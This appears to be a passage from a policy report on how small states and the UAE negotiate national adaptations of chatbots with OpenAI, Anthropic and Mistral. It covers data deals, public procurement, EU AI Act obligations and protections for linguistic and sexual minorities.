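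OpenAI has also released the Model Spec Evals, a set of test scenarios for checking how well models follow these rules. The company admits that its models do not yet fully follow the rules. A government could translate the scenarios into its language and report the failures, which would take less work than negotiating a new rule.

The limits on national adaptation apply only to products that OpenAI offers directly to consumers. The company encourages, but does not require, organisations that build on its models to follow the same principles. In one of the Model Spec's examples, an organisation instructs the model to oppose affirmative action, and users may not know about the instruction. Some prohibitions apply everywhere, including those on persecution, mass surveillance and eroding participation in civic processes.

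Neither Anthropic nor Google appears to have published comparable rules for national versions. Under Anthropic's statement of values for Claude, the model should respect the world's diversity and, by default, give balanced information on contested political questions. Businesses can adjust some of Claude's defaults, but the statement gives governments no special right to do so. Anthropic's agreement with Rwanda, like its Icelandic pilot, is mainly about using Claude in public services.

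The French company Mistral offers governments much more control. Mistral AI's *Announcing AI for Citizens* (2025) criticises "one size fits all" AI and offers to train models together with a state to suit its language and culture. The state can also run the model on its own computers. Mistral promises to respect local laws and cultural values, but the announcement sets no limits like OpenAI's on what a government may change. This arrangement resembles a national model and would leave Mistral's ordinary chatbot unchanged.

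### What a small state can bargain with

Iceland's 2024 plan acknowledges that there is "no way to ensure" that companies adopt Icelandic technology, but says most are willing if it does not involve too much effort or expense. Iceland succeeded with OpenAI by doing much of the work itself, and Icelandic was useful to the company as a test case for other small languages. Companies will be less interested in such test cases once several countries have offered them.

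Exclusive data can make up for a small market. Iceland released most of its language resources openly, but it also made an agreement with the Writers' Union under which authors can contribute book manuscripts that are not online. The programme cuts the manuscripts into fragments of about 500 words, shuffles them, and omits the authors' names by default. A model can learn vocabulary and style from the fragments but cannot easily reproduce a book or imitate its author by name. However, it also learns little about how a long Icelandic story develops.

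Iceland put these fragments into open corpora. If it had used them to bargain with one developer instead, their authors would have needed to agree to that use, and other companies' models would not have improved.

A small government can also influence developers through public purchasing. Luxembourg, with fewer than 700,000 people, chose Mistral as a strategic partner for its public administration. The prime minister promised "European-style artificial intelligence with a Luxembourg touch", according to the Luxembourg government's *Mistral AI and Luxembourg enter into a strategic partnership* (2025). A contract could make that promise specific by requiring, for example, a minimum score on questions about Luxembourg's law in Luxembourgish, French and German. Such a requirement can be enforceable, unlike an expression of goodwill in a press release.

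Even a generous contract from a small state would bring a frontier developer only modest revenue. According to Global Government Forum's *Greek government strikes deal with Open AI to use tools for education* (2025), British officials and OpenAI discussed giving every UK resident premium ChatGPT for an estimated £2 billion, though the government never seriously considered it. At the same price per person, Iceland would pay about £12 million. Developers also offer governments very low introductory prices. OpenAI gave US federal agencies a year's access for one dollar. A government buying on those terms would have little money to withhold until the renewal.

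Several small states could ask for more by negotiating together. The three Baltic countries, with about six million people in total, could write one set of contract terms and tests, with separate questions for each language and legal system. A developer would then have to negotiate only once. Iceland has proposed an international project like this, with shared data standards and a common leaderboard, but governments negotiated all four agreements in the table separately. OpenAI set a goal of ten projects with individual countries or regions for the first phase of its programme, so governments have a reason to compete with one another.

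The United Arab Emirates has far more to offer than any of these states, and Estonia and Iceland cannot match its investment or data centres. The Abu Dhabi company G42 is building a one-gigawatt data centre campus as part of a project that OpenAI leads, and an investment firm backed by G42 bought OpenAI shares in 2025. *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi’s G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that OpenAI is working with G42 on a special ChatGPT for the country's government.

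### What EU law requires

Members of the European Union can also use law, since the AI Act applies to any developer that offers a model in the EU. The Act requires training summaries, in which large developers are supposed to list the top 10% of the web domains they scraped, by amount of content, but the AI Accountability Lab found no summaries that named specific websites.

Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Estonia could press the Commission to demand the missing lists of crawled websites. These lists would help a ministry check whether a developer had crawled its largest websites, but they might omit a small court's site even if the developer had used it. Wales and Iceland are outside the EU and cannot press the Commission from within, though they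 could read any list that developers published.

The Act's rules for general-purpose models do not require developers to represent any particular culture. The closest requirement applies to high-risk systems, such as software that marks exams or decides who receives public benefits. The training data for these systems must take account of where people will use them, as far as their purpose requires. This rule does not cover a general chatbot that advises a tenant in Tallinn.

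A quota for training data would not help small countries much. Iceland has about 0.005% of the world's population, so a quota based on population would entitle it to that share of the training data. The 4 billion words it has already supplied, at two tokens per word, would make up about 0.02% of a 36-trillion-token training set. Requiring developers to publish test results for every official EU language would be more useful, because it would expose weak performance without prescribing a model's training data or opinions. Welsh and Icelandic are not official EU languages, so the requirement would have to name them separately.

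### When a government asks for something its minorities oppose

A government negotiates on behalf of everyone in its territory, including people who disagree with it. One person who worked on the Emirati version of ChatGPT told Albergotti that the UAE hopes the chatbot will project a political line consistent with the monarchy's. This version is for the government's use and may restrict some content. OpenAI will still offer the public its global ChatGPT, adapted where Emirati law prohibits certain content.

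The exception for local law matters most to minorities, whom OpenAI's rules protect more from a government's requests than from its laws. If a country banned the promotion of LGBTQ+ content, a user who asked about gay rights might receive only a message that the law forbids the answer. In its policy on national adaptation, OpenAI promises to tell users in each affected response what type of information it removed and why. A gay teenager would then know that something was missing but still not have the information.

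In some countries, residents could go to court to challenge a law that censored a chatbot. The European Convention on Human Rights protects freedom of expression and binds Iceland, Estonia, Greece and the United Kingdom, but the UAE is not a party to it. If a ministry instead privately asked a developer to use training examples that favoured one view of a minority's history, the chatbot's answers might change without users being told. Residents would then have no law to contest and might not know that anything had changed.

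A well-meant request can also cause conflict. Iceland has prepared a campaign that asks the public to help identify bias and toxic language in Icelandic text, so that models learn what to avoid. The ministry argues that technology companies should not make these decisions alone. But 18% of Iceland's residents speak Icelandic as a second language, and they may be less likely to take part. Native speakers could overlook an insult that immigrants would recognise, or judge an immigrant's complaint about Icelanders to be offensive. In Estonia, Russian speakers could face the same problem if the state asked only Estonian speakers to judge answers about the Soviet period.

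Iceland's school pilot offers a partial model for including minorities whom a government's requests to a developer might leave out. The teachers' union helped design the pilot and recruit participants, and ETUCE publicly corrected the company's description of it. A government that negotiates over a model's answers could give minority organisations a similar role. They could read its requests before the developer receives them, write some of the test questions and publish their own assessment of the results. The Sámi parliaments could do this in Norway, Sweden and Finland, since they already represent the Sámi there.
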